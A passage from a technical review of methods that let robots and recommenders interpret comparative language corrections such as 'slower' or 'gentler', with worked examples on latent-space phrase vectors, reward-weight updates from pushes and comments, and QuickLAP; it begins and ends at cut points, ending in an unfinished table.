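- Delivery B travels at 0.75 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s².

A cuts the speed by 37.5% and doesn't change the braking, while B cuts the speed by about 6% and the braking by 75%. For a user who gives speed 80% of the weight, A is the gentler delivery, with a weighted reduction of 30% against 20% for B. For a user who weighs the two equally, B is gentler, by about 41% to 19%. Both users want less of each property when they say "gentler", but a robot with one fixed direction for the word would choose the wrong delivery for one of them.

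In *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) mention a similar proposal about the word "safe", that safety has several parts and people weigh them differently. They study such words in film recommendation, where a user may ask for something "less violent" or "more thought-provoking" than the last suggestion. They call a property a *soft attribute* if no verifiable fact settles which items have it but people can still sensibly say that one item has more of it than another.

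Balog and colleagues measured how far people agree on 60 attributes taken from recorded conversations about films. Each rater saw an anchor film and usually ten others, all of which they had watched, and sorted the others by whether they had "less", "about the same" or "more" of the attribute than the anchor. This gave about 250,000 comparisons between pairs of films. Agreement was 0.962 for "scary" and 0.946 for "violent", but 0.808 for "original" and 0.766 for "overrated". These figures overstate agreement, because they count "about the same" as agreeing with either of the other answers.

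Raters agreed much more about which film was more "intense" (0.937) than about which was more "boring" (0.791). This suggests that the two words, though they look like opposites, are not the ends of one scale, because people who agreed on which film was more intense would then also agree on which was more boring. Reversing the sign of a direction is safe for "fast" and "slow", but a designer should check that it works for evaluative words before using it there.

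The raters' comparisons were harder to predict than tags, the labels that users attach to films. A simple method that searched reviews for the attribute scored 0.80 at separating tagged films from untagged ones, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero is chance, but only 0.11 on the comparisons. A model trained on the comparisons reached 0.485. Knowing which films people call violent, for example, is evidently little help in predicting which of two films they would call more violent.

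### Different senses and different thresholds

Two people who disagree about whether a film is violent may rank films in the same order but draw the line in different places, or they may have different kinds of violence in mind. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) calls the first *subjectivity of degree* and the second *subjectivity of sense*.

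Their system starts with a recommender that has placed every film in a latent space using only people's ratings. For each tag they then look for a direction in that space, known as a *concept activation vector*. The score of a film x for "violent" is:

s(x) = v · x

Here v is the vector for "violent". Training adjusts v so that films a person tagged "violent" score higher than films the same person tagged only with other words. Each comparison uses only one person's tags, so it doesn't matter how violent a film must be before that person calls it "violent". To predict whether someone would use the word, the system checks whether s(x) exceeds that person's threshold.

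A word that people use in different senses needs more than one vector. Someone who uses "funny" for slapstick will rank films differently from someone who uses it for dry satire. Göpfert and colleagues divide the users into groups and learn a vector for each group. They then move each user to the group whose vector best explains that user's tags, relearn the vectors, and repeat until the groups stop changing.

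Users who disagree about what counts as "slow" still mean the same thing by "slower". But if one user uses "gentler" to refer to speed and another uses it to refer to braking, a robot that uses only one meaning will change the wrong property for one of them.

In simulations, Göpfert and colleagues gave one tag three unrelated senses. A single vector ordered about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 92% for separate vectors. The team also trained its method on the comparisons that Balog and colleagues had collected. The correlation with new raters' judgements was 0.523 with one vector per word and 0.667 with several, with about four senses per word on average.

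Some of that improvement may come from the flexibility of using several vectors. Göpfert and colleagues included a control tag for whether a film came out in an odd or even year, which should have no senses and no useful direction. Allowing several senses still raised its accuracy from 0.505 to 0.593. Tags with known multiple senses gained more, about 17 to 21 percentage points, so the method also appears to find real differences in meaning.

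When a user says "more funny" or "less violent", the system adds or subtracts the matching vector from its representation of that user's tastes, and recommends films again. Recommendations improved over successive corrections, but the test used simulated users. In the version with real film data, these users shared the system's vectors for the words. The test could not show what happens when the system misunderstands a word.

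### Checking how many readings a word has

*From Knots to Knobs* (2026) examines how clearly a word picks out any property. It splits a film recommender's internal representation into many separate units and measures which units respond to which tags. Names of actors and directors matched a few units closely, while vague tags such as "boring" were among the least distinct.

In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) object that a single latent direction can mix several meanings without anybody noticing. A score for an essay's "originality" might reflect new ideas, unusual style or an odd structure. They define softness as the range of valid interpretations a description allows. In a study with 62 participants, some people explained what descriptions such as "well argued" meant to them, and others rated how soft the same descriptions were. Descriptions with more distinct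 interpretations tended to be rated softer (rank correlation 0.73).

Two coders who grouped the interpretations often disagreed about which ones meant the same thing, though the number of groups they counted differed by at most one for 70% of the descriptions. It seems easier to tell that a word is ambiguous than to list its senses.

Holter and colleagues then automated the estimate. A language model writes ten ways to measure the description, and a second program calculates how different they are. The result correlated at 0.742 with people's ratings. If the readings vary widely, their system asks a question before it builds anything. A robot could do something similar with "gentler" by generating possible readings and checking whether they lead to different deliveries. If every reading leads to the same delivery, the robot doesn't need to ask.

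### Changing the list of properties

All of this assumes that the system's representation includes the relevant property. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses cases where it doesn't. Its method, FLEX, uses language to determine which features belong in the reward function and demonstrations to determine their weights.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes up to three edits, in this order:

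1. **Add** a missing feature, such as distance to the laptop, and write the code that computes it.
2. **Generalise** a feature that is too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronics.
3. **Mask** features that don't matter, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The order matters because a newly added feature may need broadening, and the system should determine relevance only after the features are final. The robot then estimates the weights from demonstrations, assuming that people usually, but not always, demonstrate high-reward paths.

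The tests of FLEX used small grid worlds that needed different combinations of edits, and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored at least 0.99 in six of the seven cases and 0.91 in the one that needed only generalisation. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when adding was enough but 0.59 when generalisation was needed. When the language model was asked to rewrite the whole list at once, scores varied from 0.64 to 0.99. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so a current model might do better at the single rewrite.

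In simulated arm tasks with five successive corrections, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two and continued to perform well, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people then typed their own corrections and rated FLEX above two alternatives for understanding their intent. The researchers had told them which preference to communicate and shown them the ideal path, so the study tests whether FLEX can learn a given preference, not whether it can handle two people who mean different things by "safer". FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to fill in what a person means, and the paper acknowledges that this breaks down for unusual or personal preferences.

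This division of labour also discards part of a comparative correction. FLEX assumes that language carries no information about weights, so "stay *even further* away from the laptop" doesn't change them. If distance to the laptop is already a feature, there may be nothing to edit. The direction is lost too, because "closer to the laptop" and "farther from the laptop" need the same feature, and only a demonstration can show which one the user wants. For the arm with the cup, speed is already a feature, so "a bit slower" would leave the reward function unchanged, and the arm would still make the next delivery at 0.8 m/s.

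## Learning a shared space for phrases and behaviour

Unlike FLEX, the method of Yang and colleagues keeps the direction of a correction. They train a system to represent a phrase such as "move slower" as a vector in the same latent space as the robot's movements. The system can then add this vector to the movement it has just shown, on the assumption that the user would prefer the result. Hirota and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later extended the method and its tests.

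Training has two stages. The system first learns what phrases mean, without any information about what anyone wants. It then learns one person's reward function from that person's corrections.

### Learning what phrases describe

Each example in the first stage has two trajectories (recorded movements), A and B, and a phrase describing how B differs from A. If the robot moves more slowly in B, the phrase can be "move slower", even if every user would prefer A. These examples are easy to produce because a program can measure both speeds and attach a suitable phrase.

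The team built two datasets of this kind in robot simulators. In Robosuite, an arm lifts a cube near a bottle, and in Meta-World, an arm presses a button. The team chose features such as height, speed and distance to each object, and wrote phrases for more and less of each. GPT-3.5 then expanded the phrases to 629 sentences for Robosuite and 660 for Meta-World. To get varied behaviour, the team trained simulated arms under many reward weights and recorded 448 trajectories in Robosuite and 324 in Meta-World. The team used the hand-made features only to label the pairs, not as input to the network.

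One encoder turns a trajectory into a vector φ, using camera images, readings from the arm's own sensors and the arm's actions. The other encoder is T5, an existing language model, which turns the phrase into a vector ψ (psi) of the same size. Training adjusts them to reduce the alignment loss:

L_align = −log σ(ψ · (φB − φA))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The difference φB − φA is the arrow from the first trajectory to the second. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it is positive when the phrase and the difference point in roughly the same direction.

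A latent space with only two dimensions is enough to show how this works. Suppose the first coordinate tracks slowness and the second tracks height, with invented values:

| Delivery | Vector φ |
|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| 0.6 m/s | (0, 0.2) |
| 0.4 m/s | (0.4, 0.2) |

Let A be the delivery at 0.8 m/s and B the one at 0.4 m/s, with the phrase "slower". The difference is (0.8, 0), and the loss depends on where the phrase vector points:

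| Vector for "slower" | Dot product | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), pure slowness | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly height | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| (−1, 0), the opposite direction | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

Training on many pairs turns the embedding of "slower" towards the slowness coordinate. It also changes the trajectory encoder so that slowness has a consistent direction in the shared space.

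The alignment loss alone has a loophole. Doubling the first vector to (2, 0) cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.18 although its direction is no better, so training could keep lowering the loss by stretching the vectors. A second term discourages this:

L_norm = α · (max(‖φA‖ − 1, 0) + max(‖φB‖ − 1, 0)) + β · (‖ψ‖ − 1)²

The double bars mean the length of a vector. Trajectory vectors are penalised only if they are longer than 1, while phrase vectors are penalised whenever their length differs from 1. Both papers print the last term as ‖ψ − 1‖² but explain it as keeping the length close to 1. In the simulations, α was 1 and β was 0.1.

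### From a correction to a reward

In the second stage, the user watches one trajectory and comments on it. The system adds the phrase vector to the trajectory vector and treats the sum, φ + ψ, as an improved trajectory. This trajectory exists only as a point in the latent space, so no robot has to perform it.

For "slower" after the delivery at 0.8 m/s, the imagined improvement is (−0.4, 0.2) + (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.2). The reward network then learns from two comparisons, both with the Bradley–Terry formula:

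L_explicit = −log P(φ + ψ is better than φ)

L_implicit = −log P(φ + ψ is better than φ + ψ′)

In the first comparison, the user would prefer the improved trajectory to the one shown. In the second, ψ′ is the vector of a phrase the user didn't say. If the user asked for a slower delivery when they could have asked for a higher one, slowing down would probably help more than raising the path. The system draws several such phrases at random from its collection and averages the loss over them. Hirota and colleagues add a number δ that sets how much the implicit loss counts.

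Suppose the unspoken phrase is "higher", with the vector (0, 1), which gives an imagined trajectory at (−0.4, 1.2). The real system uses a neural network for the reward, but two weighted sums are enough to show the effect:

| Weights on (slowness, height) | "Slower" beats the delivery shown | "Slower" beats "higher" | Total loss, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 73% | 50% | 1.01 |
| (2, 0.5) | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |

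Under both rewards, the user would prefer a slower delivery. Only the second gives the user a reason to mention speed and not height, so its implicit loss is much lower. In the researchers' simulations, using both losses together worked better than using either alone.

### Improving a trajectory without learning a reward

The shared space also allows a shortcut. After each correction, the robot can search a fixed set of recorded trajectories for the one whose difference from the last best matches the phrase. The score for a candidate φ′ after a trajectory φ is:

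ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ · ‖φ‖)

In tests with 15 corrections in a row, repeated 100 times, this improved the trajectories in both simulators but didn't reach the best available ones. Hirota and colleagues attribute the gap to the method's lack of memory. Each step uses only the latest phrase, so the robot can cycle among good but not ideal trajectories.

The score itself may make loops more likely. The papers describe it as cosine similarity, but the printed formula divides by the lengths of the two trajectory vectors, where a true cosine would divide by the length of their difference, φ′ − φ. Under a true cosine, every slower delivery at the same height would tie, because the differences all point in exactly the direction of "slower". Under the printed formula, if the vector lengths are similar for all candidates, the winner is the one farthest along the phrase's direction, which for "slower"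 is the slowest delivery in the set. The user would then say "faster" and might get the fastest. A robot that stored both corrections could look for a speed between the two, but this robot no longer has the first.

### Results in simulation

The team tested the shared space on trajectories and sentences kept out of training. A test example counts as correct if ψ · (φB − φA) is above zero. Accuracy was 84.9% in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, compared with about 50% for guessing the direction.

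The researchers got these figures by first training only the trajectory encoder, with T5 frozen, and then training both together. When they left T5 frozen throughout, accuracy was 76.3% and 73.4%. Training T5 as well therefore cut the share of phrases pointing the wrong way from about one in four to about one in six. This is consistent with the problem with "faster" and "slower" in ordinary word embeddings.

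To test reward learning, Hirota and colleagues simulated five users in Robosuite and three in Meta-World, each with random weights on the hand-made features. They compared corrections with choices between two trajectories. With corrections, the learned reward predicted the simulated users' preferences after fewer queries, and the trajectory it ranked highest was also better. With choices, the predictions also improved, but the top-ranked trajectory got worse over time.

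The test somewhat favours language, because the simulated users drew their sentences from the same GPT-expanded collection that the team had used for the shared space, and they cared only about features for which that collection had phrases. Real users can use other phrases and care about other features. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles only objects seen in training and phrases about one feature at a time. They give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of something people say that the system can't yet interpret.

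### Ten people and a spoon

The team also tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm in front of a kitchen set. The arm had to take a spoon from the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. For this test, the researchers trained a new shared space on trajectories that varied in speed, distance from the pan and success in taking the spoon.

In the first study, participants corrected one poor trajectory until they were satisfied or had made ten corrections. They rated the experience well, but the distribution of the number of corrections they needed had two peaks. One possible reason is that the robot could choose from only 32 trajectories, which may not have included what some people wanted. Hirota and colleagues also suggest that some participants had stricter criteria, and that others became more lenient as they went on.

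The second study compared corrections with choices. Each participant did 20 rounds with each method, and half of them did corrections first. After every five rounds, they saw the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Corrections | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

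Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for corrections, and each query took 11.3% less time even though participants had to type. They saved time mostly because they watched one trajectory instead of two and didn't have to struggle to choose between near-identical ones. Response times varied more for corrections because some people typed long sentences. Ratings of the learned behaviour were also significantly higher over the whole session (p < 0.05).

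Choices scored higher than language on convenience, as expected, since giving language feedback requires composing a sentence. It was less expected that the average rating in the language condition would be lower after ten rounds than after five. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five rounds may have been too high by chance, given so few participants, or that people may have been more forgiving when they had watched the robot only five times.

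The participants weren't typical users either. Their average age was about 24, and they rated their own experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5. They received sample phrases such as "move faster" and "avoid the pan better", along with instructions to want the spoon and avoid the pan, so speed was the main thing they could decide for themselves. The study is decent evidence that people can teach a robot this way and mostly like it, but it barely tests how well the method works with unfamiliar phrases or with preferences that differ widely between people.

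### The test checks only the sign

Neither paper compares the method with degree semantics, so the comparison that follows is this report's own analysis of the published equations and phrase lists.

The accuracy measure checks almost exactly the truth condition for "slower", speed(B) < speed(A). A pair in which B is slower counts as correct if the dot product is positive, whatever its size. An accuracy of 84.9% is therefore a good result for "slower" as a bare comparative.

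The measure ignores the length of the phrase vectors, so it cannot check the "a bit" in "a bit slower". The score would stay the same if the vectors for "a bit slower" and "much slower" swapped lengths, or if every phrase vector were ten times as long. The measure also counts a barely visible difference in speed as much as a large one, so some of the errors may come from pairs that a person would struggle to tell apart. A better test would compare the length of each phrase vector with the size of the difference people mean by the phrase.

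The system has few chances to learn such distances from its training phrases. The papers list the original phrases from which GPT-3.5 generated the rest, 40 for Robosuite and 60 for Meta-World. Only four of these 100 contain a *degree modifier*, a word or phrase indicating how large a difference is. All four are in the Meta-World list and use "much", as in "Make sure to go much faster, rather than slower." None of the 100 contains "a bit", "slightly" or "somewhat". GPT-3.5 may have added some modifiers when it reworded the phrases, but neither paper mentions matching them to the size of the difference. Without such matching, "much faster" could describe any pair in which B was faster by any amount.

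The lists also mix forms that differ in meaning. "Don't go too slowly, instead go quickly" combines "too", which implies a purpose, with "quickly", which implies a standard. In training, it counts as another way to say "move faster". This is harmless for finding the direction, and probably useful, since people use all these forms to ask for more speed. But the system cannot learn that "go quickly" could already be true of the delivery it has just made, while "go faster" always asks for a change.

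### Little room between "a bit" and "much"

Better data might not be enough, because the norm penalty pushes every phrase vector towards the same length. With β at 0.1 the penalty is weak, so lengths could still vary somewhat. We can estimate this variation for the two-dimensional example.

Suppose people say "a bit slower" when B lies 0.1 farther along the slowness coordinate, and "much slower" when it lies 1 farther. If the trajectory vectors stay fixed and the phrase points exactly the right way, its length n settles where the pull of the alignment loss equals the push of the penalty. For a gap of size d, this is where:

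d · σ(−n · d) = 0.2 · (n − 1)

The solution is about 1.23 for "a bit slower" and 1.74 for "much slower", so a tenfold difference in what people meant becomes a step only 1.4 times as long. Both steps are also too long. One unit of slowness in this example is 0.5 m/s, so the vector for "a bit slower" covers about 0.6 m/s, but people used the phrase for a difference of 0.05 m/s. Real training also moves the trajectory vectors, so the actual lengths could be different, but the alignment loss doesn't force a phrase vector to be as long as the difference it describes, because the loss falls whenever the dot product grows, even if φA + ψ is already far past φB.

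The limits on length also make each correction a large step relative to the space. Trajectory vectors should stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, and a phrase vector is about 1 long, so a single correction moves the imagined trajectory by about half the width of the region where real trajectories lie. If the user says "slower" after the delivery at 0.4 m/s, the imagined result is (1.4, 0.2). This point lies outside the region and corresponds to a speed of −0.1 m/s, which means the arm would move the coffee away from the user.

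A designer could fix part of this by giving the phrase vectors different lengths. The implicit loss would then help the system learn the size of a correction as well as its direction. If "a bit slower" had length 0.4 and "much slower" had length 1, the first would reduce the speed from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s and the second would reduce it to 0.3 m/s. A user who says "a bit slower" has chosen that phrase over "much slower", so the implicit loss would teach the system to prefer 0.6 to 0.3 m/s. When the vectors are nearly equal in length, the two imagined trajectories almost coincide, and the system learns almost nothing from the user's choice of words.

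### The same arrow from every starting point

T5 encodes only the phrase, so "slower" has the same vector whether the arm was moving quickly or slowly. Winn and Muresan's colour network takes both the phrase and the starting colour as input.

A fixed direction for each phrase is less of a problem here than it was for colours, because the trajectory encoder learns along with the phrases. RGB coordinates are set in advance, but training can reshape this latent space until "slower" points the same way from most starting points, and the test accuracy suggests that this largely happens. As with any coordinate learned from order alone, though, equal steps in that direction need not mean equal changes in speed.

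The starting point can even disappear from the reward training. If the reward is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates, with weights u, then:

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) = u · (φ + ψ) − u · φ = u · ψ

If the reward is a weighted sum, the shown trajectory φ cancels out of the explicit loss. "Slower" after 0.8 m/s and "slower" after 0.5 m/s would then have the same effect on that loss, although the second shows that the user wants a speed below 0.5. The neural reward network avoids this cancellation because it can assign the same step different values in different places. Hirota and colleagues assume a weighted sum to choose which trajectory to show next, but they train the final reward as a network.

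### The missing target

The simulated users in these experiments do have a target. Before giving feedback, the program finds the best trajectory under the user's true weights w. It then compares the features of that trajectory, θ*, with those of the one shown, θ⁰, and picks a feature with the probabilities:

softmax(w ⊙ (θ* − θ⁰))

The symbol ⊙ means the program multiplies each feature's weight by that feature's difference. Softmax turns these products into probabilities that add up to 1, and larger products get higher probabilities.

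For the user with the cup, who has just seen 0.8 m/s and for whom 0.6 m/s would be best, the result is −20 × (−0.2) = 4 for speed and −5 × 0.5 = −2.5 for duration. The simulated user would mention speed more than 99% of the time. The program then picks a sentence for that feature at random. The distance to the target therefore affects which feature the user mentions but not the wording, so "much slower" is as likely for a small gap as for a large one.

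The reward losses contain no such target. They compare φ + ψ with the shown trajectory and with other imagined ones, but no term accounts for φ + ψ going too far. When phrase vectors are long, the system can therefore learn preferences the user doesn't have. In the two-dimensional example, "slower" at 0.8 m/s leads to an imagined delivery at 0.3 m/s, and the explicit loss trains the system to treat this as the delivery the user prefers. But at 0.3 m/s the coffee takes 4 seconds to arrive, and under the user's own weights that delivery scores −26, which is worse than the −23.5 for the delivery at 0.8 m/s.

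Suppose the same user later says "faster" about a delivery at 0.4 m/s. If "faster" is the opposite vector, the imagined delivery is at 0.9 m/s. The system has now recorded two preferences:

- 0.3 m/s is better than 0.8 m/s.
- 0.9 m/s is better than 0.4 m/s.

No reward with a single best speed can satisfy both preferences. If the best speed were between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s, then 0.4 would be better than 0.3, and 0.8 would be better than 0.9. The first preference ranks 0.3 above 0.8, so 0.4 would also be better than 0.9, which contradicts the second preference. A best speed below 0.4 also contradicts the second preference, and one above 0.8 contradicts the first. A reward that is lowest in the middle and rises toward both ends would fit both preferences well, but it would be close to the opposite of what the user wants.

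The contradiction comes from the step length. If the phrase vectors were half as long, "slower" would lower the speed from 0.8 to 0.55 m/s, and "faster" would raise it from 0.4 to 0.65 m/s. Both changes would be improvements for this user, and together they would suggest that the best speed is between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s.

The published results don't show how often this happens in practice. The simulated users' rewards are weighted sums of features such as speed and height, so a user who dislikes speed always prefers less of it, and overshooting does harm only when it makes another feature worse. The cup example is harder because a slow delivery takes longer. Some participants in the kitchen study may well have wanted a moderate speed, and overshooting could have contributed to the fall in their ratings after the fifth round, but the study wasn't designed to detect this.

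A satisfied user causes a related problem. If a simulated user sees the best possible trajectory, all the differences are zero, so softmax gives every feature the same probability and the user still asks for a change. The instructions for the kitchen study likewise required a comparative correction in each of the 20 reward-learning rounds, so participants who liked what they saw had to find something to correct. The system would then learn that a different trajectory was better. Letting users say "that's fine" would give the system direct evidence of the target degree.

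### Phrases as axes and as multipliers

Later methods use phrases differently, and some of these problems change with them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask the user to choose between two trajectories and give a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions". This helps when two properties always occur together. If every large box in the data is red, a choice of the large box doesn't reveal whether the user cares about size or colour, but a reason does. Their system splits each trajectory vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it:

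φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The method then trains the reward so that the first part explains the choice. When the researchers changed which properties occurred together, its learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods.

Neither the length nor the sign of the phrase vector ψ affects φ∥, because both cancel out in this formula. "Faster" and "slower" would therefore define the same axis if their vectors were exact opposites. That is fine here, because the user's choice between the two trajectories supplies the direction. Because the length cancels, a modifier such as "a bit" can't affect the size of the step.

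Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, object that methods like those of Hirota and Hwang merge everything into one reward. In their method, people name the properties they want to judge, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and say which of two trajectories is better on each. One model learns a separate score for each property, and the robot learns to act on a list of requested scores. On six manipulation tasks, four of them with real robots, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or overall preferences between trajectories.

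Separate scores are better suited to corrections like "a bit slower", because a user can change the requested speed score without retraining the robot. The researchers also rescale each score by its average and spread in the data, so a designer could define "a bit" as, for example, half a standard deviation. But the model still learns each score from judgements of which trajectory was better, so half a standard deviation would be a repeatable step in the score that may not match any particular change in metres per second. And if people judge which speed is *better* rather than which is higher, a robot with a high speed score may not move fast.

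A system can also skip the latent space and let a language model choose the size of the change. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) prompts a language model to convert each request into multipliers on the robot's current settings, including its velocity and force. A multiplier above 1 means an increase and one between 0 and 1 a decrease, and the model adjusts it for expressions such as "a little", "a lot" or "way too". The result therefore depends on both the current setting and the modifier. If the model interpreted "a bit slower" as 0.75, an arm moving at 0.8 m/s would slow to 0.6 m/s, and one moving at 0.4 m/s would slow to 0.3 m/s. The multiplier changes the next movement, but the robot doesn't learn why the user wanted the change, and the model still has to estimate whether "a bit" means 0.75 or 0.95.

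## Changing reward weights, and why a direction is not a target

If a reward function is a weighted sum of named features, a system can respond to a correction by changing the weights. Several later systems build on an update rule that Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) designed for physical pushes rather than verbal corrections in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. They observed that robots traditionally treat a person's push as a disturbance and resume their original behaviour once the person lets go. They argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, so a push is evidence that its reward function is wrong.

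### From a push to a weight

The robot first estimates the path the person wanted. It takes its planned path, bends it in the direction of the push and spreads the bend smoothly along the rest of the movement. It then adds up each feature along both paths. If Φ_R is the list of totals for the planned path and Φ_H the list for the corrected one, the difference is ΔΦ = Φ_H − Φ_R, and the new weights are:

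w_new = w_old + α · ΔΦ

If the corrected path stays farther from the person, the weight on distance to the person goes up. The learning rate α sets how much it goes up.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from two assumptions. People tend to choose corrections that raise their reward without too much effort, and the true weights are probably close to the robot's estimate. After some approximations, the best weights after one push are those that maximise:

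w · ΔΦ − ‖w − w_old‖² / 2α

The first term grows with the difference in reward between the corrected path and the planned one, and the second penalises large changes to the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. The term for the person's effort drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights.

Ten people tried the method on a robot arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. They pushed with less force and for less time than with an arm that didn't learn, and the arm's paths were closer to the ones the researchers had asked for. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, but they didn't find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode". A user would see roughly this if a weight crossed a threshold and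 the best path suddenly changed.

The method bends paths in space, and Bajcsy and colleagues note that preferences about timing would need a different approach. The original version therefore couldn't interpret a person holding the arm back to slow it down.

### When one push changes two features

Even if the arm could interpret that push, it might learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose it starts with weights of −10 on speed and −5 on duration, so that it prefers 0.8 m/s among the three speeds in the first table. The user holds it back to 0.6 m/s. Speed falls by 0.2 m/s and the delivery takes 0.5 seconds longer. With α = 2, the new weights are:

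speed: −10 + 2 × (−0.2) = −10.4

duration: −5 + 2 × 0.5 = −4

The arm now prefers 0.6 m/s, as the user wanted, but only because the weight on duration changed. If that weight had stayed at −5, the speed weight would have had to fall below −12.5. The robot has mostly learned that the user doesn't mind waiting, so it might also start taking long detours around a laptop.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call these *unintended corrections*. To avoid them, they update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, after rescaling the features so that the result doesn't depend on the choice of units. In the cup example, speed changes by half its range across the three deliveries and duration by a third of its range, so the robot would update only the speed weight. That weight would pass −12.5 after seven such pushes.

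One simulated user wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This user had to correct the robot during 3.56 time steps on average when it updated one weight at a time, compared with 5.24 when it updated every weight. The results with 12 real people were mixed. Updating one weight at a time produced a better reward when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the robot protected the angle better but learned the height less well.

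Losey and colleagues also describe a more exact way to choose the feature. For each weight, the robot would work out how its best path would change if that weight changed, then pick the weight whose effect is most like the push. This was too slow to calculate during a movement, so they assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. That assumption is false for the cup, because over a fixed distance a change in speed always changes the duration. The shortcut also leaves out how much a given change in weight changes behaviour.

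### Learning weights from comments

A comment can name the feature directly. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied this in a game where a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes. A teacher who can see what each shape is worth then sends chat messages. The system extracts two things from a message: its sentiment ζ (zeta), a number for how positive or negative it is, and a vector f for the features it concerns. It then uses linear regression to find weights for which:

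ζ ≈ f · w

For "Good job", f describes what the learner just collected. For "Top left would have been better", it describes the objects in that corner. "The light-blue squares are high valued" refers to a feature directly and has a sentiment of +13. With the team's settings for prior uncertainty and noise, that one message would move the weight on blue squares from 0 to 13 × 25 / 25.5, or about 12.7.

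Sumers and colleagues then paired new teachers with the artificial learners. The basic version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score. A second version treated mentioning something without obvious sentiment as approval, and treated features the teacher didn't mention as unimportant. It earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had also been able to see their scores.

Those assumptions suit "pink circles" but not "a bit slower", which a sentiment program would probably score as neutral. The second version would then treat the phrase as approval of whatever feature it names, so if that feature is speed, the robot would learn that the user likes speed. The regression also estimates how good a feature is, whereas a user who says "slower" is asking for a change from the last behaviour. Users had no need to ask for such changes in the game, because each object either had a given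 colour and shape or didn't.

### How QuickLAP combines a push with words

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's words to interpret a push that the person makes at the same time. It calls a language model, GPT-4o, twice, each time with the person's words and how much the push changed each feature.

The first call returns a relevance mask r, which is 1 for each feature the person seems to be talking about and 0 for the others. The second returns a proposed shift μ in each weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1. For example, if a driver steers away from a cone and a puddle while saying "Stay away!", the mask may include both, and the second call may return small shifts with moderate confidence. "Stay away from cones" should select only the cone and produce a larger shift with more confidence.

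For each feature, the system then chooses the change in weight δ that maximises:

δ · ΔΦ − Λδ² / 2 − (μ − δ)² / 2σ²

The first two terms come from the rule for pushes. Λ (lambda) is the resistance to change, and it depends on the mask. With the published settings, Λ is about 1 for a relevant feature and about a million for an irrelevant one. The third term pulls δ towards the language model's proposal. Its strength depends on σ², the uncertainty about the words, which the system calculates from the confidence:

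σ² = k² · (1 − m)² / (m + ε)²

Here k is a constant and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives the update:

δ = (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

When confidence is high, σ² is close to zero and δ is close to μ, so the push hardly matters. When confidence is low, σ² is large and δ approaches ΔΦ / Λ, the update from the push alone. If the mask is 0, Λ is so large that the weight barely moves whether confidence is high or low, unless the model reports a confidence of exactly 1. In that case σ² is zero, Λ drops out of the formula, and the weight shifts by the full μ even though the mask marked the feature as irrelevant.

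Suppose the user holds the cup back by 0.2 m/s while saying "a bit slower", and the language model proposes a shift of −0.5 in the speed weight. With k = 1, the update is:

| Confidence | σ² | Change in the speed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | −0.50 |

Since Λ is 1, each result is a weighted average of −0.2, a change in speed, and −0.5, a change in a reward weight. The formula can average them only because the settings treat one unit of a feature as equal to one unit of reward weight, and nothing about the user determines that ratio.

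Two details of the implementation would interfere with "slower". The prompt specifies a μ between 0 and 6 in one place and a change "with direction" in another. A model that follows the first instruction can't output the negative shift that "slower" requires. The program also caps the size of μ at five times the size of ΔΦ to keep the updates stable. If the user speaks without touching the arm, ΔΦ is zero, so the cap is zero and the words have no effect. Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by speech alone to future work.

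### QuickLAP in simulation and with drivers

In the simulations, a program with known weights provided the pushes and sentences such as "Be careful" and "Steer clear of the cone." The table shows the mean squared difference between the learned and true weights, so lower is better. Both sets of weights are normalised first, so their overall scale doesn't affect the result.

| Task | Push only | Push with mask | QuickLAP |
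|---|---|---|---|
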